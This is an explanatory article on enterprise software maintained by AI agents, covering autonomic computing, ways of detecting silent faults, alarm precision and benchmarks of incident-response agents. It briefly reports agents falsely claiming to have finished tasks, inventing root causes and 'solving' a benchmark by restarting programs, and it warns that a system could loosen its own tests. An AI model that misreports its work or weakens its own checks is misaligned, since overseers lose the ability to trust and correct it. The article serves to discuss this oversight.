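# Enterprise software that repairs and extends itself, and how people oversee it

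## What a self-maintaining enterprise system is

A self-maintaining enterprise system consists of a company's business software and a maintenance system attached to it. The maintenance system monitors the business software, finds features that malfunction, writes and releases repairs, and builds new features, with little or no human action at each step. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025), a survey, makes the same distinction between a managed system, which deals with users, and a managing system, which adjusts the managed one. The distinction matters because a mistake in the maintenance system can break business software that was working.

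A repair starts from a feature that used to work, or that someone once specified, so there is usually a right answer to check it against, such as a contract, a tax table or last month's version. A new feature has no earlier version to check against. Suppose a company's customers ask for one monthly invoice instead of one per order. Somebody has to decide whether discounts then apply per order or per month, and until then, nobody can say whether the new code is correct.

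### Enterprise software, and what makes some of it critical

Enterprise software is software an organisation uses to run its operations. A resource-planning system keeps stock, purchasing, sales and accounts in one set of records, so a sale lowers the stock count and appears in the ledger without anyone typing it twice. An invoicing system takes an order, looks up prices, applies discounts and tax, and issues the bill. Payroll software calculates each employee's pay from hours, contract and tax rules.

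Companies rarely run these products as the vendor ships them. According to IBM's 2001 manifesto *autonomic computing*, the fees for installing and customising some resource-planning systems were several times the price of the initial licence. Two firms that bought the same product may therefore run rather different software, and a patch that fixes a fault at one may be useless at the other.

Software is business-critical if its failure stops the company trading, corrupts its records or puts it in breach of its legal duties. A payroll failure can do all three. People tend to measure the damage in downtime. *The dawning of the autonomic computing era* (Ganek and Corbi, 2003) cites an estimate that outages after security incidents cost brokerages as much as $4.5 million an hour and banking firms $2.6 million. These figures are more than twenty years old and, like all downtime figures, they leave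 out the cost of software that keeps running but writes wrong records.

For example, suppose a wholesaler issues 20,000 invoices a day, one per order, from software with 600 features. A change to the software makes one feature, the volume discount, wrong for orders split between two warehouses, which are 2% of all orders, or 400 a day. The software overcharges these orders by $15 each on average, or $6,000 a day in total. Nothing crashes, the other 98% of invoices are right, and the wrong ones look like any other invoice.

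### Autonomic computing and its loop

The idea of enterprise systems that maintain themselves is older than language models. In March 2001 Paul Horn, IBM's director of research, told the National Academy of Engineering that complexity had become the industry's main obstacle, and IBM published its manifesto that October. IBM's argument was largely about people. It expected a shortage of skilled staff as computing spread, and it thought that even enough staff could not react as fast as interconnected systems required. Ganek and Corbi added that about 40% of outages were caused by operator error, which they blamed on the systems' complexity rather than poor training. IBM called its remedy autonomic computing, after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious effort.

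Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, turned the manifesto into a research agenda. They divided self-management into configuration, optimisation, healing and protection. Healing includes finding and repairing faults. The scheme hardly covered building new features. An autonomic system would look for, test and install upgrades, but people elsewhere would write them.

Their main illustration is an accounting system. An upgrade installs five new modules, and within minutes automated tests find faulty output in three of them. (The drawing shows an amount as $102.98 in one version and $1,102.98 in the other.) The system immediately returns to its old version. A diagnostic component then combines log files with a map of which modules depend on which, and infers that one of the three is at fault. The last automated step is to send a problem ticket to a software developer,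 who debugs the module.

Behind the illustration stands a control loop, which the field calls MAPE-K, for monitor, analyse, plan, execute and knowledge. The loop reaches the business software through sensors, which read its state, and effectors, which change it. Telford (2004), in *The Autonomic Computing Architecture*, a set of IBM slides, shows what each step hands to the next:

1. **Monitor.** The system collects details such as response times, memory use and log entries, and organises them into a symptom, meaning a described situation that needs analysis.
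2. **Analyse.** It decides whether the symptom calls for a change and, if so, what type of change.
3. **Plan.** It creates or selects a series of actions that would bring the change about.
4. **Execute.** It carries out the plan through the effectors. The action may be large, such as adding a server to a group, or as small as altering one setting.

All four steps use shared knowledge: the administrators' policies, known symptoms and often a model of how the parts of the software connect. Monitoring continues after the last step, so the effect of a change becomes input for the next pass.

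In Telford's example, a log event shows that an application has stopped. The manager retrieves the state of the affected service, checks it against the conditions of a policy, and restarts the application as the policy prescribes. IBM's tools also had a symptom database, a file that paired text patterns in logs with known solutions. Both mechanisms suit faults that produce a clear signal and that somebody has seen before. At the wholesaler, they would keep the invoicing application running but would not stop it from overcharging 400 customers' orders a day, because the fault produces no "stopped" event and no log line that matches a pattern.

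More flexible policies were available, and *A survey of Autonomic Computing* (Huebscher and McCann, 2008) describes three kinds. Event-condition-action rules specify a response directly, such as adding servers when 95% of a web server's response times exceed two seconds and spare machines are available. Administrators write these rules by hand, and the rules can conflict, sometimes in ways that appear only at runtime. Goal policies specify a desired state, such as a response time under two seconds, and let the manager decide how to reach it. Utility functions score every state, so the manager can choose the least bad one when it cannot reach the goal, but people find these functions very hard to define. With all three, the planner mostly composed its changes from existing parts, by adding servers, altering settings or swapping components.

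### The eight-stage loop

*Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* still uses the loop to sort the literature. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, August 2026) divides the same work into eight narrower stages for data pipelines, the chains of programs that carry data from its source to reports and other software. The paper follows several faults through these stages. In one, a team renames a column from "customer_id" to "cust_id" in a file that other programs read. The table approximately matches the eight stages to the older loop.

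| Stage | Step in the older loop | The renamed column |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Monitor | A validation check fails when the file arrives |
| Triage | Analyse | The system classes the fault as a changed data format and finds 14 data models and two dashboards at risk |
| Diagnose | Analyse | It compares the file with the last good one, identifies the rename and retrieves a similar incident from four months earlier |
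| Plan | Plan | It selects a prepared procedure for renamed columns, which drafts a code change and a notice to the other team |
| Approve | No separate step | One engineer approves the change |
| Remediate | Execute | Automated tests run, the change goes in, and the system reloads the affected data |
| Verify | Monitor, on the next pass | The system repeats the failed checks and confirms that the data downstream is up to date |
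| Learn | Knowledge | It stores the whole episode for later diagnoses |

The largest difference from the older loop is the approval stage. In the older loop, people exercised their authority in advance by writing policies. Eshun and colleagues keep the policies but also make some actions wait for a person's approval. They also make verification a separate stage, in which the system watches for a set period before closing the incident. The stored record notes whether a person confirmed the recovery or only the system did, because a service may recover by coincidence, and a later diagnosis shouldn't rely on a fix that had no effect.

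The paper presents the design as a prescriptive proposal and reports no results from a long-running deployment. The design is therefore good evidence of how engineers now divide the work, but not of how well that division performs.

### What language-model agents added

An agent, in this context, is a language model that works in a loop, choosing and using tools such as log searches, code editors and deployment commands. Its main contribution is to write the corrections for which the accounting system of 2003 needed a developer. In the self-healing that Kephart and Chess described, a system would match a diagnosis against known patches and alert a human programmer if none fitted. Apart from early research on automated program repair, systems at that time could only choose among actions that people had prepared. No library of patches contains a correction for one wholesaler's discount on split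 orders, but an agent can read the discount code, write the correction and draft a test for it. It can also add the monthly invoice, once somebody has decided how the discount should work there.

This ability adds risk, because engineers can test a prepared action long before anyone needs it, but freshly written code is new every time. Huebscher and McCann warned that healing must not harm the system further, for example by introducing new bugs, and this matters more when healing means writing code. Mistaken instructions are also a risk. Kephart and Chess expected autonomic systems to reduce human error overall but to magnify the consequences of any error people made in stating their goals.

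Perhaps for such reasons, some current designs don't make full use of the new ability. Eshun and colleagues let language models investigate faults but allow the planning agent to pick only from a library of approved procedures. If none applies, the agent must hand its findings to an engineer. Genie ZeroOps, a commercial product in their comparison, goes further. According to Databricks' mid-2026 announcement of a preview version, the agent proposes fixes for faulty data jobs, tries them on copied data and applies them after a user approves.

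### Terms for changes and releases

Production is the live system that customers and staff use, as opposed to test copies. Running software emits telemetry, which consists of measurements, logs and traces of individual requests. The maintenance system relies on telemetry to monitor production.

A mitigation restores service without necessarily removing the cause of a fault. Restarting a program is a mitigation, and so is a rollback, which returns the software to its previous version. A repair changes code, configuration or data to remove the cause. If the wholesaler rolled back to the version before the faulty change, new invoices would be correct again, but customers already overcharged would not get their money back, and the fault would return with the next attempt to release the same change.

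Two techniques limit how many people a bad release can affect. A canary release sends a small share of traffic to the new version first and compares its behaviour with the old version's. A feature flag is a switch that turns a feature on or off without a new release. Neither helps much without some way to tell right results from wrong ones, which testers call a test oracle. For the volume discount, the oracle might be a person with the customer's contract, or a table of orders with the correct totals worked out in advance.

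### Risk classes and autonomy levels

How much freedom a maintenance system should have depends on what it is about to change. The three risk classes defined here are a working convention, not an industry standard:

- **Class 1:** a change that people or the system can undo in minutes and that alters no records, such as restarting a stuck program.
- **Class 2:** a change that can be undone but alters records or affects many users. A correction to the discount calculation belongs here, since it changes the amounts that the software writes on invoices.
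- **Class 3:** a change that cannot be undone, such as deleting the only copy of old invoices, or any change to the maintenance system's own tests, monitoring or permissions.

Eshun and colleagues similarly grade actions as low, medium or high risk. Their policy lets a system retry a failed task by itself up to five times a day per pipeline, requires one approval before a rollback, and rates data deletion and changes to a database's structure as high risk. Class 3 also includes changes to the maintenance system's own checks, because a system free to loosen its tests could pass any change, including a class 2 change that the original tests would have stopped.

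The autonomy levels are also a convention. They resemble the five stages that Ganek and Corbi expected companies to move through, from basic, where all the work is manual, to autonomic.

| Autonomy level | What the maintenance system does | Nearest IBM stage of 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watches and reports | Managed: tools gather the data, staff analyse it and act |
| 2 | Proposes changes for approval | Predictive: the system recommends, staff approve and start the action |
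| 3 | Carries out listed class 1 actions and reports them | Adaptive: the system acts within agreed service levels |
| 4 | Makes and releases changes within a fixed scope, without approval of each | Autonomic: business policy governs the system |

IBM's stages described a company's whole computing operation, whereas the levels here can differ between parts of the software. The wholesaler might allow level 3 for restarting programs and keep everything involving prices at level 2. Customers moved through IBM's stages slowly at first. In 2004 Telford reckoned that most still managed their systems with hand-set parameters and scripts.

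The step from level 3 to level 4 is a large one because the system may now release code that no person has read, whereas at level 3 a person has seen every permitted action in advance. Eshun and colleagues would not allow this, since their policy requires a human decision for every production deployment. None of the eight commercial products they describe writes new code and releases it without approval.

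## Finding features that malfunction

A maintenance system can only repair the faults it detects. A crash is easy to detect because it usually produces an error message and complaints from users within minutes. The wholesaler's discount fault produces neither, so finding it requires a different kind of check.

### Errors, slowness and service levels

Faults are easiest to find when the software stops or reports its own failure. A crashed program no longer responds, and a failed web request usually returns an error code that monitoring tools can count. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large services, recommends starting with four measurements: how long requests take, how many arrive, what share fail, and how close the system is to full capacity. Slowness is somewhat harder to spot than failure because averages hide it. A service with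 an average response time of 100 milliseconds may still take five seconds to respond to each of the slowest 1% of requests, so engineers count the requests in each range of response times.

Some requests fail in any large system, so its operators set a service-level objective (SLO), such as "99.9% of requests succeed over 30 days". The remaining 0.1% is the error budget. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* points out that an alarm triggered whenever the error rate over ten minutes reaches 0.1% could fire 144 times a day while the service still met its objective. Google prefers to measure the burn rate, the speed at which a service uses up its budget. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days. One suggested rule is to call an engineer when the burn rate exceeds 14.4 over both the last hour and the last five minutes, by which time the service has used 2% of its 30-day budget.

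If the wholesaler sets an objective of 99.9% correct invoices, it can tolerate 20 wrong invoices a day. The discount fault produces 400 a day, which is a burn rate of 20, and if orders arrive evenly the rule would fire after about 43 minutes. But the rule needs a count of wrong invoices, and the software records all 400 as successes, so the measured burn rate is zero.

Google counts a successful response with the wrong content as an error, and says only end-to-end tests can detect it. At the wholesaler, such a test would place an artificial order in the live system and compare the invoice with a total someone had worked out in advance. Google warns that artificial requests can represent only a small portion of what users do, and that their success can hide the failures of real requests. For example, an artificial order shipped from one warehouse would keep passing while split orders went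 wrong.

### Unusual numbers

Statistical anomaly detection replaces a fixed limit with a range learned from past data. The detector might record the total value of invoices each hour for several weeks, then raise an alarm when a new total is far outside the usual range for that hour and weekday. Nobody has to define a correct result, so the method can find faults that no one thought of, provided they change a number the system measures.

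The discount fault hardly changes the obvious metrics. An extra $6,000 spread over 20,000 invoices raises the average invoice by 30 cents, which ordinary variation in what customers buy would hide. A detector that tracked the average discount on split orders alone would see a change of $15 per order. But somebody would first need a reason to track split orders, and tracking every combination of order properties would produce many more false alarms.

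Google's engineers generally avoided monitoring that learns its own thresholds, except for simple rules that detect unexpected changes in request rates. That advice is about a decade old and comes from Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering*, which now has a completely rewritten edition. Still, it is not clear that language models have removed the difficulty. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) tested models that search system logs for signs of an attack. The models explained real attacks fairly accurately but also flagged a lot of harmless activity, apparently because they reacted to any odd name or high volume.

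### Wrong results without an error

A software failure is silent if it produces a wrong result without reporting an error. *FlyCatcher* (Souza, Lou and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which 39% of the failures examined were silent. Such figures include only failures that somebody eventually noticed. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the software that serves language models, argues that silent failures are rare in bug reports and incident reviews because most companies have nothing in place to detect them.

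Finding a silent fault requires a test oracle that works on live data. The ideal oracle for invoices would be a second, correct invoicing system, which nobody has, so companies rely on partial substitutes.

An invariant is a statement that must hold for every record, for example that an invoice's total equals the sum of its lines, minus the discount, plus tax. This invariant holds on all 400 wrong invoices because the software calculates the total correctly from the wrong discount. A stricter invariant, requiring the discount to match the percentage in the customer's contract, would catch the fault. But it duplicates the discount logic, and somebody has to write it and keep it up to date.

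Invariants seem to catch the mistakes their authors anticipated but few others. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026), language-model agents made 243 attempts to build factory simulations, and 30 of the results contained silent errors. Confirming that a simulation built and ran caught none of the 30, while eight checks on its behaviour caught 16. Fifteen of those 16 were the same type of error, in which an operator was busy at a stopped station, and a single check written for that situation caught them all. The eight checks caught only one of the other 15 silent errors.

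Souza and colleagues tried to reduce the work of writing invariants by deriving them from existing tests. A typical test adds an item to a list, removes it and confirms that the list is empty. Their tool uses a language model to generalise the test into a checker, which keeps its own count of items as the program runs and compares it with the program's result. From 400 tests of four systems, the tool produced 334 checkers, and 300 of them reported no violations when the systems' full test suites ran. A checker cost about $0.60 to generate.

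The checkers found few defects, though. The researchers planted small defects in one of the systems and selected 1,822 that the original tests had missed. The checkers caught 26, or 1.4%. The researchers inspected 30 of the missed defects by hand and found that 18 were harmless changes, so the share of real defects caught may be nearer 3 or 4%. In the other 12 cases, the tests never ran the faulty code. Live traffic might run more of it, which is a reason to use such checkers in production.

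Reconciliation compares two records of the same fact, as an accountant compares the books with a bank statement. It works only if the records have separate origins. The wholesaler's ledger agrees with its invoices because it copies their amounts, so comparing them misses the fault. But if the website calculates the total on an order confirmation before the order goes to a warehouse, the confirmation has the right discount and differs from the invoice by an average of $15 for the 400 split orders. Customers' payments are another independent record, since some customers pay the amount they expected, but payments may arrive weeks later.

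A metamorphic check can test software without knowing the correct output. *LLM Assisted Coding with Metamorphic Specification Mutation Agent* (2025) defines a metamorphic relation as how a function's output should change when its input changes in a particular way. For instance, changing a number's sign must not change its square. Researchers have applied the idea to tax software, for which a full oracle, or source of correct answers, is too expensive to be practical, according to *Metamorphic Debugging for Accountable Software* (2024). A test in *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025) compares two people who are identical except that one is blind, and checks that the blind person's tax is lower, without calculating the correct amount. The paper also compares several taxpayers at once, for example to confirm that tax never falls as income rises.

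For the wholesaler, the useful relation is that splitting an order should not change its total discount. If a customer's contract gives 5% off orders over $250, a $300 order should get a $15 discount. But when two warehouses ship the order in parts worth $180 and $120, the faulty code compares each shipment with the $250 limit and gives no discount. The maintenance system can find this fault by taking real orders that shipped from one warehouse, pricing each on a copy of the software as one shipment and as two, and comparing the results. This test would not find a fault that gave every customer 4% instead of 5%, because the split and unsplit totals would still agree.

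| Check | What it shows for the discount fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes, error rates, response times | Nothing unusual | Misses it |
| Service-level objective for failed requests | Burn rate of zero | Misses it |
| Anomaly detection on the average invoice | A rise of 30 cents | Almost certainly misses it |
| Anomaly detection on discounts for split orders | A fall of $15 per order | Catches it, if somebody set up this measure |
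| Invariant on the invoice's own arithmetic | The sums add up | Misses it |
| Reconciliation with the ledger | The amounts agree | Misses it |
| Reconciliation with the order confirmation | 400 differences a day | Catches it, if the confirmation has a separate calculation |
| Metamorphic check on splitting | The discount changes | Catches it |

### From a wrong invoice to a faulty feature

An invoice depends on several features, including price lookups, tax rules and rounding, so a failed check doesn't identify which one is responsible. The system can narrow the search by comparing affected records with unaffected ones. Suppose the reconciliation flags 400 of 20,000 orders. If all 400 were split between warehouses and none of the others were, splitting is clearly involved. Real data is usually messier. Large orders are probably split more often than small ones, so order size will also appear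 connected with the fault until the system compares split and unsplit orders of the same size.

Recent changes are the next place to look. The benchmark paper *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study of a large cloud service that attributed 39.5% of high-severity incidents to bugs in code or configuration. A silent fault may be weeks old by the time of the first alarm, so the alarm's date is a poor guide to which change caused it. The maintenance system can instead repeat the check on progressively older stored orders until the differences disappear, then list the changes made just before they began.

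Feature flags make the search more exact. If the new discount code has a flag, the relevant date is when somebody switched it on, which may be long after the code's release. If the software logs which flags were active for each request, the system can also compare error rates with the flag on and off. A better test is to price the same orders twice on a test copy, changing only the flag. If the error appears only with the flag on, that feature is involved, although the fault may lie in how it interacts with another feature.

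### Complaints, and specifications that are wrong

Users examine results that no automatic check covers. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reviews eight weeks of silent failures in one live system of language-model agents. The system's thousands of tests and hundreds of other checks stopped 87% of known incidents from recurring but prevented no new ones. The best detector was a person reading the output. But that system produced text, and a reader may notice a strange paragraph sooner than a missing $15.

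Complaints about invoices reveal faults slowly and come mostly from customers who were overcharged. A customer must compare the invoice with the contract to notice the discount fault. If one in 200 overcharged customers does so and complains, the wholesaler receives two relevant complaints a day among all its other messages. Undercharged customers have little reason to write.

An agent can read every complaint, look up the orders and search for a property they share. Only 2% of orders are split, so if splitting had nothing to do with the problem, the chance that two given complaints both concerned split orders would be 1 in 2,500. A match like this is weaker evidence than those odds suggest if the agent has tried hundreds of properties, because some will match by accident, but it is still a good reason to run the metamorphic check.

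Sometimes a feature works as specified, but the specification is wrong. For example, a manager may have written that the $250 limit applies to each shipment, when the contracts apply it to the whole order. The code then passes its tests, and checkers derived from those tests would enforce the manager's mistake. The behavioural checks in *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* similarly missed the errors that came from misreading the specification. To find such a mistake, the company needs evidence from outside the specification, such as a contract or a complaint.

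The metamorphic check raises the same alarm in both cases, so the alarm alone doesn't show whether the code or the specification needs to change. The maintenance system should pass that question to whoever is responsible for pricing, because if it changed the code by itself, it would be changing the company's commercial terms.

### How many alarms are real

Alarms can go off when nothing significant has happened, or fail to go off when something has. Google defines precision, which measures the first failure, as the share of detected events that were significant. It defines recall, which measures the second, as the share of significant events that the monitoring detected. A system that raises an alarm about everything has perfect recall, but its precision is too low to be useful.

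Precision, the share of alarms that point to real faults, is often much lower than people expect. Suppose the maintenance system checks each of the wholesaler's 600 features every hour, or 14,400 checks a day. A check on a healthy feature raises a false alarm 0.1% of the time. On average, one check a day is on a faulty feature, and it has a 90% chance of detecting the fault. The system then averages 14.4 false alarms and 0.9 real ones a day, so only about 6% of its alarms are real.

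Bayes' rule gives the general form of this calculation:

P(fault | alarm) = P(alarm | fault) × P(fault) ÷ P(alarm)

The vertical bar means "given". P(alarm | fault) is 0.9, and P(fault) is 1 in 14,400. P(alarm) covers both true and false alarms and is 15.3 in 14,400. P(fault | alarm) is therefore about 6%, as before. The false-alarm rate of 0.1% is the probability of an alarm given no fault. The probability of no fault given an alarm is about 94%, because faults are rare, so a 0.1% false-alarm rate doesn't mean that 99.9% of alarms are real.

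The rule also shows that reducing false alarms would improve precision far more than catching more faults. Catching every fault would raise precision only from 5.9% to 6.5%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to 38%.

An easier remedy is to act only when two different checks agree. If their errors are independent, both give a false alarm on the same healthy feature once in a million checks, or about once every ten weeks. Both catch a real fault 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). About 98% of the joint alarms are then real, but the pair misses 19% of faults.

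Checks are usually not independent, because they tend to share data, authors and assumptions. If a price list loads an hour late, the reconciliation and the anomaly detector may both flag healthy features as faulty. If one language model writes two checks from the same specification, both will probably contain the same misreadings. If one in ten false alarms from the first check coincides with a false alarm from the second, the pair produces 1.44 false alarms a day, a hundred times the earlier figure, and precision drops from 98% to 36%. If both checks miss exactly the same faults, the pair misses 10% of faults instead of 19%, but the second check doesn't help find the missed ones.

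Small error rates also add up. In a trial of one system, 169 of 5.5 million checks by Souza and colleagues' checkers failed, and the researchers counted these as false alarms. The rate was 0.003%, but the failures occurred in less than seven hours. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) reports one false alarm in 20 tests of a language-model agent that watched mostly healthy industrial machines. The paper describes this as much better than existing systems, but a 5% rate at the wholesaler would mean 720 false alarms a day.

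Large companies get far more alerts than the wholesaler in the earlier example. *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) reports on nine days of alerts from more than 200 systems at a large internet company. Over 70% of the systems averaged at least 200 alerts a minute. Four services that the researchers studied closely had about 10.7 million alerts and 618 incidents in total, or about 17,000 alerts per incident. One incident can set off many alerts, so the ratio doesn't show what share of the alerts were false alarms, but the researchers found that much of the volume was noise. Some thresholds were so low that normal variation crossed them all day, and scheduled restarts caused a burst of alerts every night.

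Their remedy is a filter that treats an alert as noise if it occurs in much the same pattern as an artificial alert that fires every minute. In tests on the last three days of data, it removed about 95% of alerts. At that rate, more than 500,000 would remain over the nine days. The filter might also remove alerts about silent faults. For example, an alert about the wholesaler's discount that fired steadily from the day somebody set up the check could look like noise.

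Google found that engineers who receive too many alarms start to skim or ignore them, and that a person can respond urgently only a few times a day. An agent can investigate all 15 of the wholesaler's daily alarms, but it may find a cause where none exists and then change working code. To test for this, a benchmark needs cases in which nothing is wrong.

ORCA-bench (Gong and colleagues, 2026) includes such cases. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) reports that ORCA-bench gives agents recorded telemetry and asks them to detect incidents and find each one's root cause or causes. ORCA-bench has 884 incident tasks and 195 controls without a fault, and it varies how specific the initial report is, when detection happens and whether other faults are present. The weakest model invented an implausible root cause in 40% of its reports. We can infer little about the best models from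 this figure, but it shows that a fluent diagnosis is poor evidence of a fault.

The controls make up 18% of ORCA-bench, whereas at the wholesaler all but one of the 14,400 daily checks concern a healthy feature. A detector's precision on the benchmark therefore doesn't predict its precision in live use. On a set with the benchmark's share of controls, a detector with the wholesaler's error rates would raise about 796 true alarms and probably no false ones, but in live use 94% of its alarms would be false.

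Asking a second language model to judge the first one's report may not help much. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared ways to spot agents that wrongly claim to have finished a task. For the same amount of human review, simple classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many false claims as the best language-model judge. The paper recommends checking the claim directly against the state of the system when more is at stake. For the wholesaler, an alarm about discounts should therefore first lead to a comparison of actual invoices with actual contracts, which changes nothing in production. The agent must be free to conclude that no fault exists.

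## Diagnosing the cause and restoring service

Once a comparison with customers' contracts confirms that some invoices are wrong, the maintenance system must stop more wrong invoices from going out, then find and remove the cause. It can often stop the errors with only a rough idea of the cause, but it needs an exact one to make a repair. The wholesaler overcharges its customers by $250 an hour on average, so the system shouldn't wait for a complete explanation before acting. But an action based on a wrong explanation may break something that was working and leave the fault in place.

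### The steps of an investigation

An agent usually begins by collecting logs, measurements and traces of requests, and checking the state of each program, without changing anything. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 simulated failures to diagnose and fix in live test systems. The agents issued about 19 to 28 read commands before their first attempt at a fix, mostly to retrieve a component's current state or its logs. Claude Code and Codex, two general-purpose coding agents, used only 2–3% of their tool calls for measurements and traces, compared with 15–17% for Stratus, an agent with tools built for this work.

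More kinds of evidence help some recovery methods more than others. In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on 302 incidents in a demonstration web shop, first with logs alone and then with system events and measurements as well. With the added data, a simple statistical classifier chose a valid remedy in 46% of incidents, up from 6.6%. Five language models that could retrieve reference material improved less, and two of them did not improve at all.

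The next step is to form several hypotheses and look for a test for which they predict different results. For the discount fault, the metamorphic check has already shown that a $300 order loses its discount when two warehouses ship it. The table lists three possible explanations.

| Hypothesis | What it predicts | What the wholesaler finds |
|---|---|---|
| The new discount code compares each shipment with the $250 limit | On a test copy, split orders are right with the code's flag off and wrong with it on | This happens |
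| The warehouse software now reports each shipment as a separate order | Split orders are wrong whether the flag is on or off | They are right with the flag off |
| Somebody raised the limit in the customers' contract records | A $300 order from one warehouse also loses its discount | It keeps its discount |

The program that shows a fault often isn't the one that causes it, which is why the table includes the second hypothesis. The invoicing software prints the wrong amount, but it receives the discount from one program and the shipment data from another. An agent therefore needs a map of the dependencies between programs so it can trace the fault to its origin.

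Agents don't always trace a failure far enough back to find its cause. In one of Clark and colleagues' problems, disk reads occasionally failed. Every agent they examined blamed the application's error handling, and none proposed checking the disk.

Agents also tend to settle on a cause too early. Clark and colleagues ran the problems with and without harmless disturbances, such as an unrelated program that crashed and restarted by itself. The disturbances lowered the share of correct diagnoses for every combination of agent and model. For Claude Code, the most accurate, the share fell from 72.6% to 62.6%. The agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the failure they were looking for. In several runs, an agent found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it as unrelated to the disturbance the agent was pursuing.

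### Why correlation misleads

A change released shortly before a fault is an obvious possible cause, but timing is weak evidence when changes are frequent. A company that releases a change every hour will find one in the hour before every fault, including faults caused by a failing disk. If staff switched on the new discount code, loaded a price list and updated the warehouse software on Monday night, and the wholesaler's wrong invoices began on Tuesday, all three changes would fit the timing equally well.

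Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, has used current models in real incidents. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (2026), he rates them as superhuman at reading logs and traces but still poor at telling causation from correlation, and he doesn't think they can replace human judgement. This is one engineer's experience rather than a measurement, but he works for a company that sells such a model and has little reason to understate its abilities.

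Cognition, which sells an agent for responding to incidents, reports a similar problem. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) says that agents still stop at the first plausible cause until an engineer tells them to investigate further. Cognition's product runs a second agent that checks the first one's reasoning for mistakes such as treating a correlation as a cause, ignoring telemetry that contradicts the conclusion, or confusing the trigger of a failure with the underlying problem. This may help, although two language models can misread the same evidence in the same way.

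An experiment is more reliable than a second opinion. If all 400 of yesterday's split orders are wrong on a test copy with the flag on and right with it off, the price list and the warehouse update can't be the whole explanation, but they could still contribute. For instance, the new code might fail only with the new warehouse software. To check, the system would restore the old warehouse software on the copy and rerun the orders.

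Some failures need two causes. Clark and colleagues built one in which a hotel-booking application gave up on any internal request that took longer than 50 milliseconds and then retried it up to 30 times. This worked until a short burst of other work slowed the processors. Requests began to time out, and the retries created more load than the system could handle. At 3,000 requests a second, 30 retries each would bring the total to as many as 93,000 a second. The retries sustained the overload after the burst ended, which engineers call a metastable failure. In this group of problems, the agents reliably noticed the fault in the application, but no agent identified both that fault and the resource limit that interacted with it.

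### Choosing an action

The right mitigation depends on where the fault came from and on how much else the action would change.

| Action | When to prefer it | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | A program has frozen or filled its memory, and it worked after its last start | The cause remains, and evidence held in memory is lost |
| Switching off a flag | The fault is in one feature that has its own flag | The faulty code is still installed, and users lose whatever the feature added |
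| Rollback | The fault arrived with the latest version and no flag isolates it | Users lose every other change in that version, and the old version may not be able to read data that the new one wrote |
| Configuration change | A setting is wrong or too low, such as a memory limit or a traffic route | Nothing, if the setting was the cause; otherwise the fault may return under heavier load |

A sensible default is the narrowest action that stops the harm and is easy to undo. Rachleff and colleagues say earlier agents often tried large code changes when a rollback or extra capacity would have been enough.

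A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a correct action. Qi and colleagues listed in advance which actions on which components would be valid for each of their 302 incidents. With retrieval, five language models named the faulty program in 91% to 99.7% of incidents, but they chose a valid action in only 37% to 60%. Even when a model had identified both the program and the type of fault, its action was invalid in 39.5% to 62% of cases.

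The results varied greatly with the type of fault. When a program ran short of processor time, all five models correctly added more copies of it. None of them produced a valid action for faults in DNS, the directory that programs use to find one another's network addresses. Restarting the affected program doesn't repair the directory, and many plans left out the connection that needed repair.

Qi and colleagues also tried a fixed rule that paired each type of fault with one action. Given the correct diagnosis every time, the rule chose a valid action in 59.9% of incidents, about as often as the best language model. However, the scoring was strict and counted incomplete plans as invalid. When the researchers carried out one model's plans on a live system, all 146 of its valid plans restored service. They counted an incident as recovered only if the plan was already on the valid list, so the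 test doesn't show that the other plans would have failed.

Qi and colleagues created the faults with Chaos Mesh, a tool that disturbs running programs. Clark and colleagues object to benchmarks based on such tools because the tools produce symptoms without a real defect, so the only true remedy is to switch off the tool.

An agent can also restore service without understanding the fault. Clark and colleagues' agents restored service in 68% to 89% of runs when their diagnosis was right and in 22% to 62% when it was wrong, depending on the agent, the model and the presence of disturbances. After a wrong diagnosis, some succeeded by applying the usual remedy for a familiar symptom, and others by trying something else when they noticed that the failure persisted. Recovery is therefore weak evidence that the diagnosis was right, and the maintenance system shouldn't close an incident merely because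 service has returned.

Restarts are especially misleading because they can clear an alarm without removing the defect. Clark and colleagues point out that a script that just kept restarting programs could therefore "solve" 8 of 18 problems in ITBench, an earlier benchmark.

Databases seem to be harder still, perhaps because so many actions on them can damage records. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight automated systems with a human administrator on 106 problems in live databases. On average, the automated systems diagnosed 32.7% of the problems, achieved the required outcome in 19.6%, and did so without breaking a safety rule in 12.4%. The best system achieved the outcome safely in 17.9% of the problems, compared with 93.4% for the human. Two of the eight systems ran on GPT-5.5, and newer models may have narrowed the gap. A later test, *DiagDBench* (2026), also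 found persistent weaknesses in the database agents it covered, using 454 cases drawn from database manuals and companies' own diagnosis records.

### Stopping the errors and correcting the invoices

Switching off the flag is the best mitigation for the discount fault. A restart would run the same faulty code again. A rollback would work, but it would also remove every other change in that version. Switching off the flag affects prices, so it is a class 2 change at autonomy level 2, meaning the maintenance system prepares it and a person approves it. The approver needs little more than the list of 400 orders priced both ways, and should see it quickly because each hour of delay produces about 17 more wrong invoices.

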